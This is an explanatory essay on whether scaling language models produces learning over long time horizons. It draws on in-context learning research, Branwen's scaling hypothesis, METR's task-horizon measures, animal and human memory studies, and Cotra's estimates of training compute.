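# Does Scaling Language Models Produce Meta-Learning over Long Horizons?

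## What the question asks and where it came from

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. These models can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in their input, an ability that nobody designed and that appeared when developers made the models much larger. Researchers describe it as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. It works over short spans, such as a document, a conversation or a long programming session. People also learn over days, months and years, and what they learn early makes later learning easier. One of the main disagreements about how far current AI methods can go is whether more computing power will extend a language model's learning to such spans or whether that requires a different kind of system.

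### How developers train and run a language model

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. The network computes each prediction using numbers called weights; GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error, or loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over a long run the loss falls, and the weights come to encode grammar, facts and much else that helps to predict text.

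Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make whatever led to reward more likely. An episode is one attempt at a task, after which the environment resets. Programming and mathematics suit this method because a computer can check the result. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, anything a computer can grade can serve as a training environment, and developers now train their models extensively this way.

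Once the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives the example that praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights. If every conversation did change them, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates.

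Besides its weights, a released model can draw on its context window, the text it can read at one time, including what it has written itself. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 English words. Developers also surround a model with software, called a harness, that gives it tools, files, notes and a loop in which to act. A model in a harness can run a program, read the error message, try again, and save a note to a file that it reads the next morning.

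When a model's weights are fixed, its developer has to foresee what it will need. A firm hiring an accountant doesn't look for someone who already knows its ledgers, its clients and its finance director's habits, because she can learn them on the job. A language model can add to its training only what fits into its context window or its files. If models could learn as the accountant does, nobody would have to train them in advance for each job, and a single system could be put into thousands of different jobs and learn each one there. Otherwise developers must gather data or build practice environments for one kind of work after another, and automation would spread only as fast as they could do this. Transformer reports that many researchers regard the lack of such learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. The answer also bears on forecasts, because money can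 fix a shortage of compute on a schedule but can't do the same for a missing idea. A system that kept learning after release would also keep changing after its developer had finished testing it.

### Learning inside the prompt

Suppose a user gives a model three lines, "lamp becomes amplzu", "river becomes iverrzu" and "stone becomes toneszu", followed by an unfinished fourth, "garden becomes". A capable model will continue with "ardengzu". It has inferred from the examples that the first letter moves to the end and "zu" follows, a rule the user made up. The model's weights haven't changed, so if the user asks about "garden" the next day without the examples, the model won't be able to apply the rule.

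This is in-context learning, which is improvement at a task that comes from material in the context window, with the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes it as the inner of two loops. The outer loop is training, which adjusts the weights over an enormous number of texts, and the inner loop is the learning that the trained network does as it reads one text. Ordinary text contains many small tasks that repeat within a passage, such as a column of sums, a glossary or a list of misspelt words with corrections. A network that infers the pattern by the third item predicts the remaining items better. So the outer loop, which only reduces prediction error, pushes the weights towards values that make this inference possible.

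Brown and colleagues tested the inner loop by giving GPT-3 an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example ("one-shot"), or as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). They did not update the weights in any condition. They designed some tasks, such as unscrambling words or using a newly defined word in a sentence, to be unlikely to appear directly in the training text. Larger models tended to gain more from the examples, and this observation started the argument about scale.

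In a footnote, however, they explain that they use "meta-learning" only for the two-loop structure, and leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. The made-up rule above shows why it is hard to tell. Any large model was trained on text about Pig Latin, the children's game that moves a word's opening consonants to its end and adds "ay", so the model may have learned a new rule from three lines or identified a variant of an old one.

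The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), which covers how neural networks combine known parts into new wholes, points out that the learning algorithm in the inner loop can differ from the one that trained the weights. It may learn at a very different rate, update in a different way, and have its own biases. But a problem that is new to the inner loop can still be of a type that the outer loop covered many times in training. In the accountant's job, the firm's ledgers can be entirely new to a model as long as its training has covered getting to know a set of ledgers. For learning over months, it is hard to find training material in which someone or something gets to know a subject over months.

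### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) inferred that size and varied data had by themselves enabled GPT-3 to take up new tasks from a few examples, and that more of both would produce further abilities that researchers had thought required complicated designs. Branwen, an independent writer, had been highly sceptical of such claims when he first took an interest in AI in 2004. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had by contrast learned how to do common language tasks such as summarising. Branwen stressed that GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but otherwise differed little from it. Its architecture dated from early 2018, it was trained to predict the next token of internet text, and nobody had designed it to learn how to learn.

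The reasoning behind this starts from a remark that neural networks "are lazy". A network reduces its error by the easiest means available, which at small scale is usually memorisation. For example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would occupy. Storing them works well while the training text contains few sums. An internet's worth of text contains far too many to store, so the general procedure predicts better for its size. Branwen then applied the same reasoning to tasks. Large text collections contain a vast number of small tasks that differ slightly from passage to passage. At some point, storing a solution to each takes too much space, and a general procedure for learning the task at hand from its examples predicts better.

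The prediction problem gets harder as a model improves, which matters to this argument. Branwen measured progress in bits of error per character. A random guesser needs 8 bits, and knowing the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5. Knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. The figure he used for human readers was about 0.7. The differences near the end look tiny but contain most of the abilities one would want. For example, always giving "Janelle" the right pronoun, instead of guessing, lowers a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character. To gain the last fractions, a model must keep track of who is alive, what causes what and where an essay is heading. Branwen also thought that problems of intermediate frequency, similar to one another but not too similar, favour flexible learning. For very common problems,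 a model gains more from a dedicated routine for each, and for very rare ones it can do little but memorise the answer.

He calculated that 100 to 1,000 times more compute would lower the loss from GPT-3's 1.73 to about 1.24, but he did not know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did. He also listed ways the argument could fail in practice. The useful signal might require more text than exists, models might keep absorbing facts indefinitely without learning to reason, or abstraction might need a different architecture. He thought GPT-3 had made these worries look much weaker. In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he returned to the possibility that biological neurons have some near-perfect design that artificial ones lack, and judged that nobody had found any such "architecture magic".

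The 2020 essay also describes the rival position, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and named the "weak scaling hypothesis". It holds that researchers must first discover the right algorithms one by one, roughly like the parts of a brain, and that scaling each one up helps only after that. Branwen listed long-term memory among the problems these algorithms would need to solve. People who now argue that language models need a new mechanism before they can learn over months are defending a version of this view.

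GPT-3 supports the stronger claim only over 2,048 tokens, the length of its context window. The argument from prediction implies that a model becomes as good a learner as it needs to be to predict its training text, and predicting a 1,500-word passage doesn't require remembering a lesson from last month. Branwen quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, who said that meta-learning is bound to appear wherever a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes the use of that memory, and the system trains on a series of related tasks. If Botvinick is right, long-horizon learning requires memory that lasts and related tasks spread over a long time. Adding parameters provides neither, but longer documents, context windows or training episodes might.

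The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe a further problem with arguments of this type in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. They argue that the claim that loss falls with compute along a particular mathematical curve (a power law) is testable but of little interest in itself. People care about the claim that new abilities appear as the loss falls, which nobody can refute because its proponents do not say in advance which abilities will appear or when. Even the sudden appearance of an ability may be an effect of the scoring. They cite work on arithmetic in GPT models in which a seemingly abrupt jump disappeared once the researchers gave credit for nearly correct digits. The claim that scaling produces long-horizon meta-learning at least specifies an ability in advance, but testing it requires a definition of "horizon", a word that writers on AI use for quite different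 quantities.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

The best-known measure is the *task time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure has risen from seconds to many hours within a few years, and readers often take it to show that models can work, or even learn, for that long. METR, which developed the measure, rejects the claim that models can work for that long. The horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace, and the model usually finishes the work much faster than a person would.

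The *learning horizon* is the span of experience over which a system keeps improving by learning from what it has encountered. A model can have a long task time horizon and hardly any learning horizon. Suppose a company wants 400 small functions translated from an old programming language to a newer one, which would take a programmer a week. A model that knows both languages from pretraining translates the functions, runs the tests, fixes what fails and finishes the same afternoon. But the last function takes it as many attempts as the first, and when a second batch arrives the following week, it starts from the same point as before. The programmer would have found out by Wednesday that the company's date routine mishandles leap years, and she would need only three days for the second batch. The reverse is also possible, since a mail sorter whose tasks each last a few seconds may still be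 getting faster after a year.

METR's tasks do little to connect the two quantities. They are self-contained, and METR notes that most require no prior knowledge of a particular codebase, so a worker's accumulated familiarity gives little advantage. The commentary *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that tasks of 1 to 64 minutes may be too short for people to absorb much context. If so, the human times would understate the advantage of someone who has been in a job for a while. Much longer tasks might show that advantage, but it is unclear how to interpret the measure at such lengths. METR asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who receives a manager's usual feedback, or could do the job with no feedback at all. It acknowledges that its tasks can't answer this, because none of them involves repeated exchanges with a person.

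In the theory of training, *effective horizon length* is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. In next-token prediction the amount is tiny, because the next token shows whether the prediction improved. For a change in how a program plays chess, it may be a whole game. For a change in how an agent keeps its notes on a year-long project, it could be most of the year. Effective horizon length doesn't directly measure what the finished system can do, but it affects how much the system costs to train. If the only way to obtain a model that learns over a year is to reward models for how much they have improved after a year, each piece of training signal requires a year of experience, and scaling up becomes extremely expensive. If a learning skill acquired over short spans carries over to long ones, the cost could be modest.

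### What "scale alone" covers, and what would count as an answer

Many statements about the limits of scale don't specify what is being scaled. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that "just by scaling LLMs" the field will not reach human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research has returned. A defender of scale could accept both remarks as claims about pretraining but reject them as claims about everything developers have added since.

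On the strict reading, scale alone means pretraining on next-token prediction with more parameters, text and compute, and changing nothing else. This is close to what Branwen saw between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The loose reading also includes more reinforcement learning, longer context windows, and notes that the model writes and later reads back through its harness. These additions belong together in practice. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* points out that a model with a nominal window of a million tokens can become incoherent on much shorter inputs. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending-machine business, models sometimes behave erratically and lose large sums well before the window is full. Epoch AI considers further reinforcement learning one way to keep them coherent, so a longer window may be of limited use without more training.

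Both readings exclude a new learning mechanism. The clearest example would be a system that achieves continual learning (improving through a sequence of experiences without losing earlier skills) by updating its own weights as it works. A file of notes is a less clear case because it lets experience accumulate outside the weights. But the model benefits from the notes only by reading them into its context window, so the learning is still in-context learning. Periodic retraining is also hard to classify, because a developer who trains next year's model on this year's transcripts does turn experience into improvement, but the learning happens in the outer loop rather than in the model while it is in use.

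A fair test of the strict reading would take a family of models that differ only in the scale of their pretraining and give each a long series of related tasks, with feedback. The tasks should come from a field invented after the training data ended, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising something it already knows. They must also be equally difficult throughout, or in random order, so that a rising score reflects learning. The answer is yes if models trained with more compute keep improving further into the series before their scores level off. The answer is no if larger models only start from a higher score and level off after the same number of tasks as smaller ones.

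To test the loose reading, an agent with fixed weights, a long context window and its own notes would spend months in an unfamiliar job. A yes would require that the agent keep getting better at the job, that its performance fall back when someone removes its notes and history, and that successive generations, with more training and longer context windows but no new mechanism, keep improving over longer stretches. The removal test is needed in case the gain came from a developer replacing the model partway through. The answer would be no if the agent stopped improving after some days or weeks however much training, context and storage its developers added, especially if a system that updates its weights kept improving at the same work.

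A failure at one scale settles little on either reading, since a proponent can always argue that more compute would bring success. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin complained of this evasion. Measuring whether the learning horizon lengthens as compute grows, and how fast, would avoid it. The results also need to be compared with a human learning curve, because people stop improving at some tasks within weeks. If an agent plateaued at the same point as an experienced clerk, the plateau would be no evidence against the agent.

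## How people learn over long spans of time

Psychologists described learning to learn well before anyone built a neural network that did it. In 1942 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson remarked that people and animals in a series of similar learning experiments learn somewhat faster in each one. He had no data, but he sketched the curves he expected. Thomas (2019) points out in *Learning to learn* that these curves closely matched the results that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949 from experiments with rhesus monkeys.

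### Harlow's monkeys

In Harlow's task, a monkey chooses between two objects, one of which has food hidden under it. After 10 to 20 seconds, it chooses again between the same two objects, which may have swapped places. The food stays with the same object for a fixed number of trials, six in the version that later became common, and then the experimenter brings out a new pair. The monkey can only guess on the first trial with each pair, but if it finds food, it should stay with that object, and if not, it should switch. The score on the second trial therefore measures how much the monkey learns from a single experience.

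Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 such problems. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that they were right on the second trial 52% of the time in the first 8 problems, barely better than guessing, and over 90% of the time in the last 112. Each problem used new objects, so a preference for particular objects can't explain the gain.

This is the two-loop structure that Brown and colleagues later described in GPT-3. Hundreds of problems formed the outer loop, and the inner loop lasted one trial. The monkeys' skill had a very short learning horizon, since they had to remember one outcome for less than half a minute. Harlow's result is therefore a precedent for in-context learning, but it doesn't show that a fast learner over seconds will become a good one over months. The important difference is that the monkeys' outer loop never stopped. They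 improved between problem 50 and problem 300 while doing the task, whereas a released language model keeps only its inner loop.

The variety of the problems also mattered. In one experiment that Medin reviews, monkeys had 2,000 trials with only six pairs of objects and afterwards learned new problems no better than monkeys without this training. In another, the monkeys saw just four objects, but in every possible pairing, so an object that was right in one problem was wrong in another. After 216 of these problems, they did very well on new objects. Memorising the answers worked only in the first experiment. Branwen's argument about scale predicts the same effect of variety in neural networks.

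Monkeys can remember the answers to individual problems for months. Four monkeys that had trained extensively on 72 pairs of objects still chose correctly about 90% of the time after 30 to 210 days. Harlow had earlier underestimated this ability. He believed that his monkeys had gained a general ability but lost the individual answers, and he doubted that they would do much better than chance on the first trial of an old problem. Medin also questions whether the general ability is as sophisticated as it looks. He argues that the monkeys may simply carry over the feedback from an expected reward from one problem to the next, without any complex abstraction. There is a similar doubt about how sophisticated GPT-3's learning from examples is.

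Psychologists later used Harlow's task to rank species, but the task put rats at a disadvantage because its problems were visual and rats rely more on smell. In the published comparisons Thomas describes, one child got the second trial of each problem right after 100 problems, while a rat got only 60% of second trials right after 1,800. When Thomas and a colleague gave three rats a related task with scented ping-pong balls, the rats averaged 87% on second trials between the 16th and 30th problems. J. M. Warren, who had proposed the ranking, disowned it in 1974. Comparisons between people and language models run the same risk, because a test in text suits one learner much better than the other.

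### How the brain keeps what it learns

The standard account of human memory over longer spans involves two parts of the brain. Much of the evidence comes from people with amnesia, especially a patient known as H.M. Surgeons had removed most of his hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks* explains that people with such damage form almost no new memories of facts and events. They also lose recent memories but keep older ones, which suggests that a memory depends on the hippocampus at first and less so later. They can still learn new movements.

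The theory of complementary learning systems explains this as a division of labour. The hippocampus stores an experience after one exposure. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. It has to be slow because fast changes would overwrite older knowledge. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise a large vocabulary. Training it quickly on one new word damages its ability to recognise words that rely on the same connections. In the brain, the hippocampus appears to replay recent experiences during rest and sleep, so the neocortex can learn them gradually, mixed with others. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes recordings from resting animals in which patterns of activity from earlier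 behaviour recur at high speed.

*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) argues, however, that replaying everything would be a mistake. The paper simulates the neocortex as a student who learns to predict the world, and the hippocampus as a notebook that records 100 experiences and replays them to the student. When the world was perfectly predictable, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new cases. When experiences were somewhat random, replay helped at first, but then the student began to learn the random details along with the rules, and its predictions got worse. When the world was very noisy, any replay made predictions worse. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain transfers a memory only as far as this improves generalisation, which would explain why some memories depend on the hippocampus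 for life. Their simple model fits the known facts, but nobody has observed the brain selecting memories this way. Still, the result suggests that a machine that learns over months would need some way to select what goes into its weights, even if new lessons never overwrote old ones.

*The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* questions the division of labour. It accepts that the hippocampus supports learning from one trial and that older memories survive hippocampal damage better than newer ones, but argues that the evidence doesn't establish two systems that differ in how fast they store memories or how long they keep them.

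The theory does partly explain expertise. New memories that fit what a person already knows can pass into the neocortex quickly, a finding that *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* incorporates into its model of consolidation. An accountant in her tenth year absorbs a new client's books faster than she did in her first, because she already knows how such books work and has to remember only what is unusual about these. She also no longer has to think about steps that once took effort, so she can concentrate on harder ones. This kind of learning speeds up as it accumulates. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who, after learning hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster and may understand earlier ones better because of it.

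According to the essay, language models are weakest at this cumulative learning. No general method exists for carrying a lesson beyond the context window. The human brain has no such sharp boundary. Its connections change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, and its memory for events covers spans from less than a minute to many years. The essay leaves open whether machines need a similar continuum. Notes, retrieval of old material and occasional training on both might be enough, and the main obstacle may be the cost of updating a large model often or separately for each user. It adds that a model might produce new mathematics without learning the subject as efficiently as a mathematician does.

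### How much data people need

People also seem to learn from far less material than large language models do. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen's essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, counts BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, as a child-sized dataset. Someone who listened to two hours of continuous speech a day, at 150 words a minute, would hear that many words in about 15 years. At GPT-3's ratio of 1,500 words to 2,048 tokens, the dataset is about 137 million tokens. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, and a single trillion is about 7,300 times the size of that dataset. The estimate for the child is rough, but even if it were ten times higher, a trillion tokens would still be several hundred times as much.

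People often reply that words are only a small part of what a child takes in, and that sight, sound and touch make up the difference. Branwen objects that most of this input is redundant. The view from a chair hardly changes from one second to the next, and estimates of the information in an image are usually equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If an image is worth 1,000 tokens and a child sees a completely new one every second for 14 hours a day, the total after 15 years is about 276 billion tokens, still short of one trillion. With one new image every ten seconds, it is about 28 billion. The senses could therefore close much of the gap in raw quantity, but only under generous assumptions about how much of what a child sees is new.

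Branwen's other objection is that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which he thinks would be impossible if sensory bandwidth were critical. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a blind child still hears and touches. It shows that a child can do without one sense, but not how much total bandwidth matters. Branwen also notes that adding images to the training of language models has not greatly changed how quickly they improve with data. Data from robots, which should supply the experience of having a body, has not helped with other tasks either.

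Another reply is that evolution tested brains over many generations and may have given children much of what a model has to learn from text. Branwen questions whether this inherited knowledge exists. He notes that some prey animals walk within hours of birth, while human infants take more than 5,000 hours to start crawling, and he thinks the search for many specialised mental modules in the genes has failed. But his evidence counts mainly against inherited knowledge. Evolution may instead have acted as an outer loop that produced a good learning procedure, which is compatible with newborns being helpless.

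Children can also choose what to learn, by asking questions and trying things out. In theory, a learner that picks the most informative examples needs far fewer of them. Branwen doubts that children choose well, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game largely at random. Repetition may still be useful to them, since he acknowledges elsewhere in his essay that it aids memory and abstraction. Adults choose better, but most of the gap in data appears before adulthood.

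The factor of 7,300 compares a child with a network that starts from random weights, so it measures the efficiency of the outer loop. A pretrained model is more like Harlow's monkeys at the end of their training, when one trial was enough. Branwen writes that in narrow comparisons, such as learning from a few examples in the prompt, networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do. Some of his comparisons favor the networks. He compares the games that the program AlphaZero played against itself with all the games that professionals have played in history, although no professional has learned from all of those. Still, needing a lot of data for pretraining doesn't by itself make a model learn inefficiently afterwards. It does make the outer loop a bad place to learn things for which there is little data, such as one firm's habits.

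Branwen attributes the gap to language models memorising too much, so that they may never learn the general rules behind the facts. He suggests that brains avoid this because they have so many connections for the little data they receive, perhaps 100 trillion on a very loose estimate, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion weights. He proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion weights on about 100 million carefully filtered words, while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. He expects such a model to remember little and look like a failure for most of its training, then generalise much better than current ones. This remains a conjecture, since he says there is essentially no research on language models of that size. If it is right, the human ability to learn from less data comes from size and a different training schedule,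 without any new kind of memory. The model's weights would still be fixed after release.

### Persistence at a hard task

The advantage of learning on the job may be clearest when someone gets stuck. METR found that the success rate of AI models drops steeply as tasks get longer. Branwen pointed out that a fixed chance of error at every step would produce such a drop. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps, but fewer than 1% of tasks with 500. The system can backtrack and try again, but its weights stay the same, so it has the same blind spots.

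Branwen argued that people behave differently. Someone who can't do a task in four hours still has a reasonable chance of doing it in 48. A person who fails at a step at first, then repeats it many times, quickly becomes almost certain to succeed at it. This holds even when the earlier successes are millions of tokens back, counting everything the person has since seen, heard and done, with other work in between. He doubted that reading back over a context window could account for this. He predicted that models that updated their weights as they worked would show a gentler, more human decline.

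METR's data can't confirm the claim about people, because its tasks take less than a day and so can't show what happens after 48 hours. The data don't contradict the claim either, although people succeed less often at longer tasks. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's fitted curve for the people who attempted the tasks, which puts their success rate at 50% for 98-minute tasks and 22% for 16-hour tasks. But the curve compares different tasks, and the longer ones are also harder, so people could fail at most 16-hour tasks and still improve steadily during each one. METR also thinks that the participants had too little incentive to finish the long tasks, so the curve probably understates what people can do.

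Branwen's explanation for the models' decline has a more serious problem. In METR's fits, success fell faster with task length for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than for people, with slopes of −0.58 and −0.38. But the slope for Claude Opus 4.5, also from late 2025, was −0.40, almost the same as the human one, even though its weights were fixed like those of other released models. The estimate is noisy and the human baseline is weak, so a difference may remain, but the result suggests that developers can flatten the curve without letting models update their weights. METR had already found that o1, a model from 2024, was six times less likely than an earlier version of GPT-4 to fail a task by repeating an action that hadn't worked. Using feedback within a task is a form of learning, and models can evidently do some of it within the context window.

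### Four components of the gap

Persistence of this kind draws on several abilities that people rarely need to tell apart. One is learning many lessons from a single event. A researcher whose experiment fails may learn that the hypothesis was wrong, that she had been too confident in it, that a simpler test would have shown the problem in a day, and that the colleague who warned her is worth listening to. Reinforcement learning would reduce the same event to a low score. A model can write out such lessons when asked, but it is much harder to get it to pick the important ones and apply them in the right circumstances months later.

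People also decide what to practise. A pianist who keeps stumbling over one passage plays it slowly, and a young doctor who misjudges X-rays can look up how each case turned out to get feedback that the job doesn't provide. In ordinary training, a language model's developer makes these decisions.

People can also learn information that has no use at the time. Psychologists call this latent learning and first described it in rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water in a maze, but if it returns hungry, it runs straight to the food. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that language models mostly lack this ability when they learn through their weights. A model that learns in training that Plato taught Aristotle can say whom Plato taught, but may be unable to say who taught Aristotle. If the same sentence is in its context window,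 it answers both questions easily. The weights retain what the training task required, but the original text could also have been used for other tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave models a memory that returned the relevant past experience to the context window, and these models did better on many such problems. The memory was an "oracle", meaning that the experimenters made sure it always found the right item, so the experiment shows how much accurate retrieval could help but not how to achieve it. They also found that models had to practise using information within a single example before they could use it across several. Other researchers have found that models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents, though usually with low success rates.

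These abilities involve four components that discussions of the gap often conflate. *Retention* is keeping a lesson until it is needed. *Sample efficiency* is learning it from few examples. *Generalisation* is applying it in situations that look different from the original. *Self-direction* is choosing what to learn and finding or creating the feedback. Human cases show that a person can have one component without another. H.M. lost most of his ability to retain new facts. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky, whom Branwen's essay discusses, remembered almost everything he saw or heard, but he had trouble recognising people because he recalled exactly how their faces had looked and couldn't allow for changes.

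One objection to Branwen's diagnosis is that humans do better on hard tasks because they learn better, which has little to do with learning continually. A model that updated its weights every hour but needed a thousand examples to absorb one lesson would gain almost nothing from a month in an office, where most lessons come up once or twice. On this view the gap is in sample efficiency and generalisation, and letting a weak learner run for longer is like giving it somewhat more training data. If so, scaling should help, because larger models extract more from each example, as Branwen himself emphasises. But sample efficiency and generalisation can't explain the whole gap, because even a model that learned perfectly from one example would have to learn it again the next day if the lesson vanished with the context window. Retention then depends on whether notes and long contexts can hold enough,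 and on whether the model can find and use what they hold.

The evidence covers these components unevenly. Experiments that vary the size of a model and the number of examples in its prompt test sample efficiency, and also generalisation if the task is unfamiliar enough. Training models over repeated attempts at a task can reveal some self-direction, because a model may benefit from using an early attempt to explore. A single long task tests how well an agent uses feedback and retains lessons until the task ends. Testing retention beyond that requires a sequence of tasks in which an early lesson helps later, and changing the form of the later task also tests generalisation. Experiments that update a model's weights show whether it can learn new lessons without losing old ones, though the experimenter usually chooses the lessons. Workplace tasks require all four components at once, so a failure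 there is hard to trace to any one of them. Theory can address two questions that the experiments are too short to answer, which are whether training could instil these abilities over months at an affordable cost, and how much a system with fixed weights could retain and use.

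## The theoretical cost of training a long-horizon learner

If a system becomes good at learning over months only by practising it, its developer has to pay for many practice runs, each covering months. The best-known estimate of this cost is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning a model that would make the economy grow ten times as fast. Her anchors were biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain.

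### The formula

Cotra estimated the compute for a training run as

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person would get through in a second. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to judge a small change to the model. The remaining factor, K × Pᵅ, is the number of samples a model with P weights needs, each one horizon long. Cotra set α at about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many samples. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, from 2022, she noted that α was 1 in newer experiments with language models, so a model ten times larger would need ten times as many samples. With either exponent, training compute is proportional to H.

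Cotra's central estimates describe a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, and has 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With K at 1,700, the value she uses in one of her examples, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. If each sample lasts one second, training takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ operations. If each lasts a year, training the same model on the same number of samples takes 2 × 10³⁸ operations, about 31.5 million times as many. At the 2020 price Cotra assumed, the one-second version would cost $65 trillion, though she expected prices to fall and algorithms to improve.

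She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimates were about 10³¹ operations for short horizons (typically half a minute), 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones (about nine hours) and 10³⁸ for long ones (about a year). On Daniel Filan's podcast, she explained the range by asking what counts as one data point. It could be a single word for a model to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, an hour spent on a maths problem before looking up the answer, or a whole animal life, judged by whether the animal reproduced.

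The formula assumes training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested something close to this with a program that labels handwritten digits and gets a reward for each correct label. They set the training algorithm to also credit each reward to earlier labels, over a span they varied from 1 to 256 steps. With a long span, a correct "7" also reinforced many unrelated labels, and training had to average out this noise. The number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the span, although the fit was worse for short spans and large models.

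If the fixed part were a million times as large as the part that each second adds, lengthening the horizon from one second to one year would multiply the training needed by about 33 instead of 31.5 million. But nobody knows the ratio for a task like learning a job. The digits were also independent of one another, so the program never had to explore or go without feedback. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum discussion of the paper, notes that sparse rewards could increase the training needed.

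### Evolution as an outer loop

Cotra considered horizons of years because training uses experience so inefficiently. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 7,000 years of play, while professional players need a few years. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person, and that researchers were unlikely to write an algorithm by hand that could do this. She thought they would more likely use the existing algorithm as an outer loop to find a model with a better learning procedure of its own.

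Cotra saw natural selection as an outer loop of this kind. Over hundreds of millions of generations, it shaped brains, motivation and childhood so that animals learned well. Testing a slight inherited improvement in learning takes about a generation, because the improvement counts only if the animal survives and reproduces. For most of the relevant period, a generation lasted several months or years, so she took this as the naive estimate of the horizon for meta-learning. The analogy concerns the length of one trial. She considered a separate scenario in which developers would have to repeat all of evolution's computation, with a median of about 10⁴¹ operations, and gave it much less weight.

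She also applied the formula to a more modest learner, a model that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. The result was 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $200 million. She thought the cost might be why nobody had yet demonstrated such a model.

The analogy to evolution probably overstates the horizon, because natural selection included no test of an animal partway through its life. A developer can give a model an unfamiliar subject, test it after a day, and change the weights accordingly. This is good enough only if progress after a day predicts progress after a year sufficiently well.

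The size of the genome is another reason to expect training to take less computation. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, far less information than the brain's synapses, so whatever it encodes about learning over a lifetime must be fairly compact. If a model needs only as many long samples as this amount of information implies, Cotra's median falls to about 3 × 10³³ operations, some 30,000 times below her long-horizon figure. She was sceptical of this assumption because it implied that the video-game learner would have cost only a little over $2 million in 2020, and researchers had tried to build such systems without success.

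### Could shorter training be enough?

GPT-3 acquired in-context learning from feedback on single tokens, so that skill did not require training over a long horizon. Cotra describes the view that prediction will also teach a model nearly everything it needs for longer skills, by giving it concepts that a little further training can adapt. Suppose the training text includes a programmer's complete work log, in which some late entries make sense only in light of an early mistake. Predicting those entries tests whether the model has retained the lesson, and the model's developer doesn't have to wait to see how the programmer's career turns out.

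The saving depends on how often such entries occur. Cotra estimates that a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, which is 100 million tokens a year. If one token in a million depends on a lesson from months earlier, such a token appears about once every four days of reading, and the effective horizon could be days instead of a year. If only one token in 100 million does, the saving disappears. GPT-3 is weak evidence about such lessons, because Cotra's impression was that a person could do most of its few-shot tasks in under a minute from the description alone.

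Human feedback can also replace a distant reward. Adults praise small children for brushing their teeth, so the children learn the habit long before it makes a difference to their health. But this works because the adults already know that brushing will help. People know much less about which notes an agent should keep in the first week of a year-long job.

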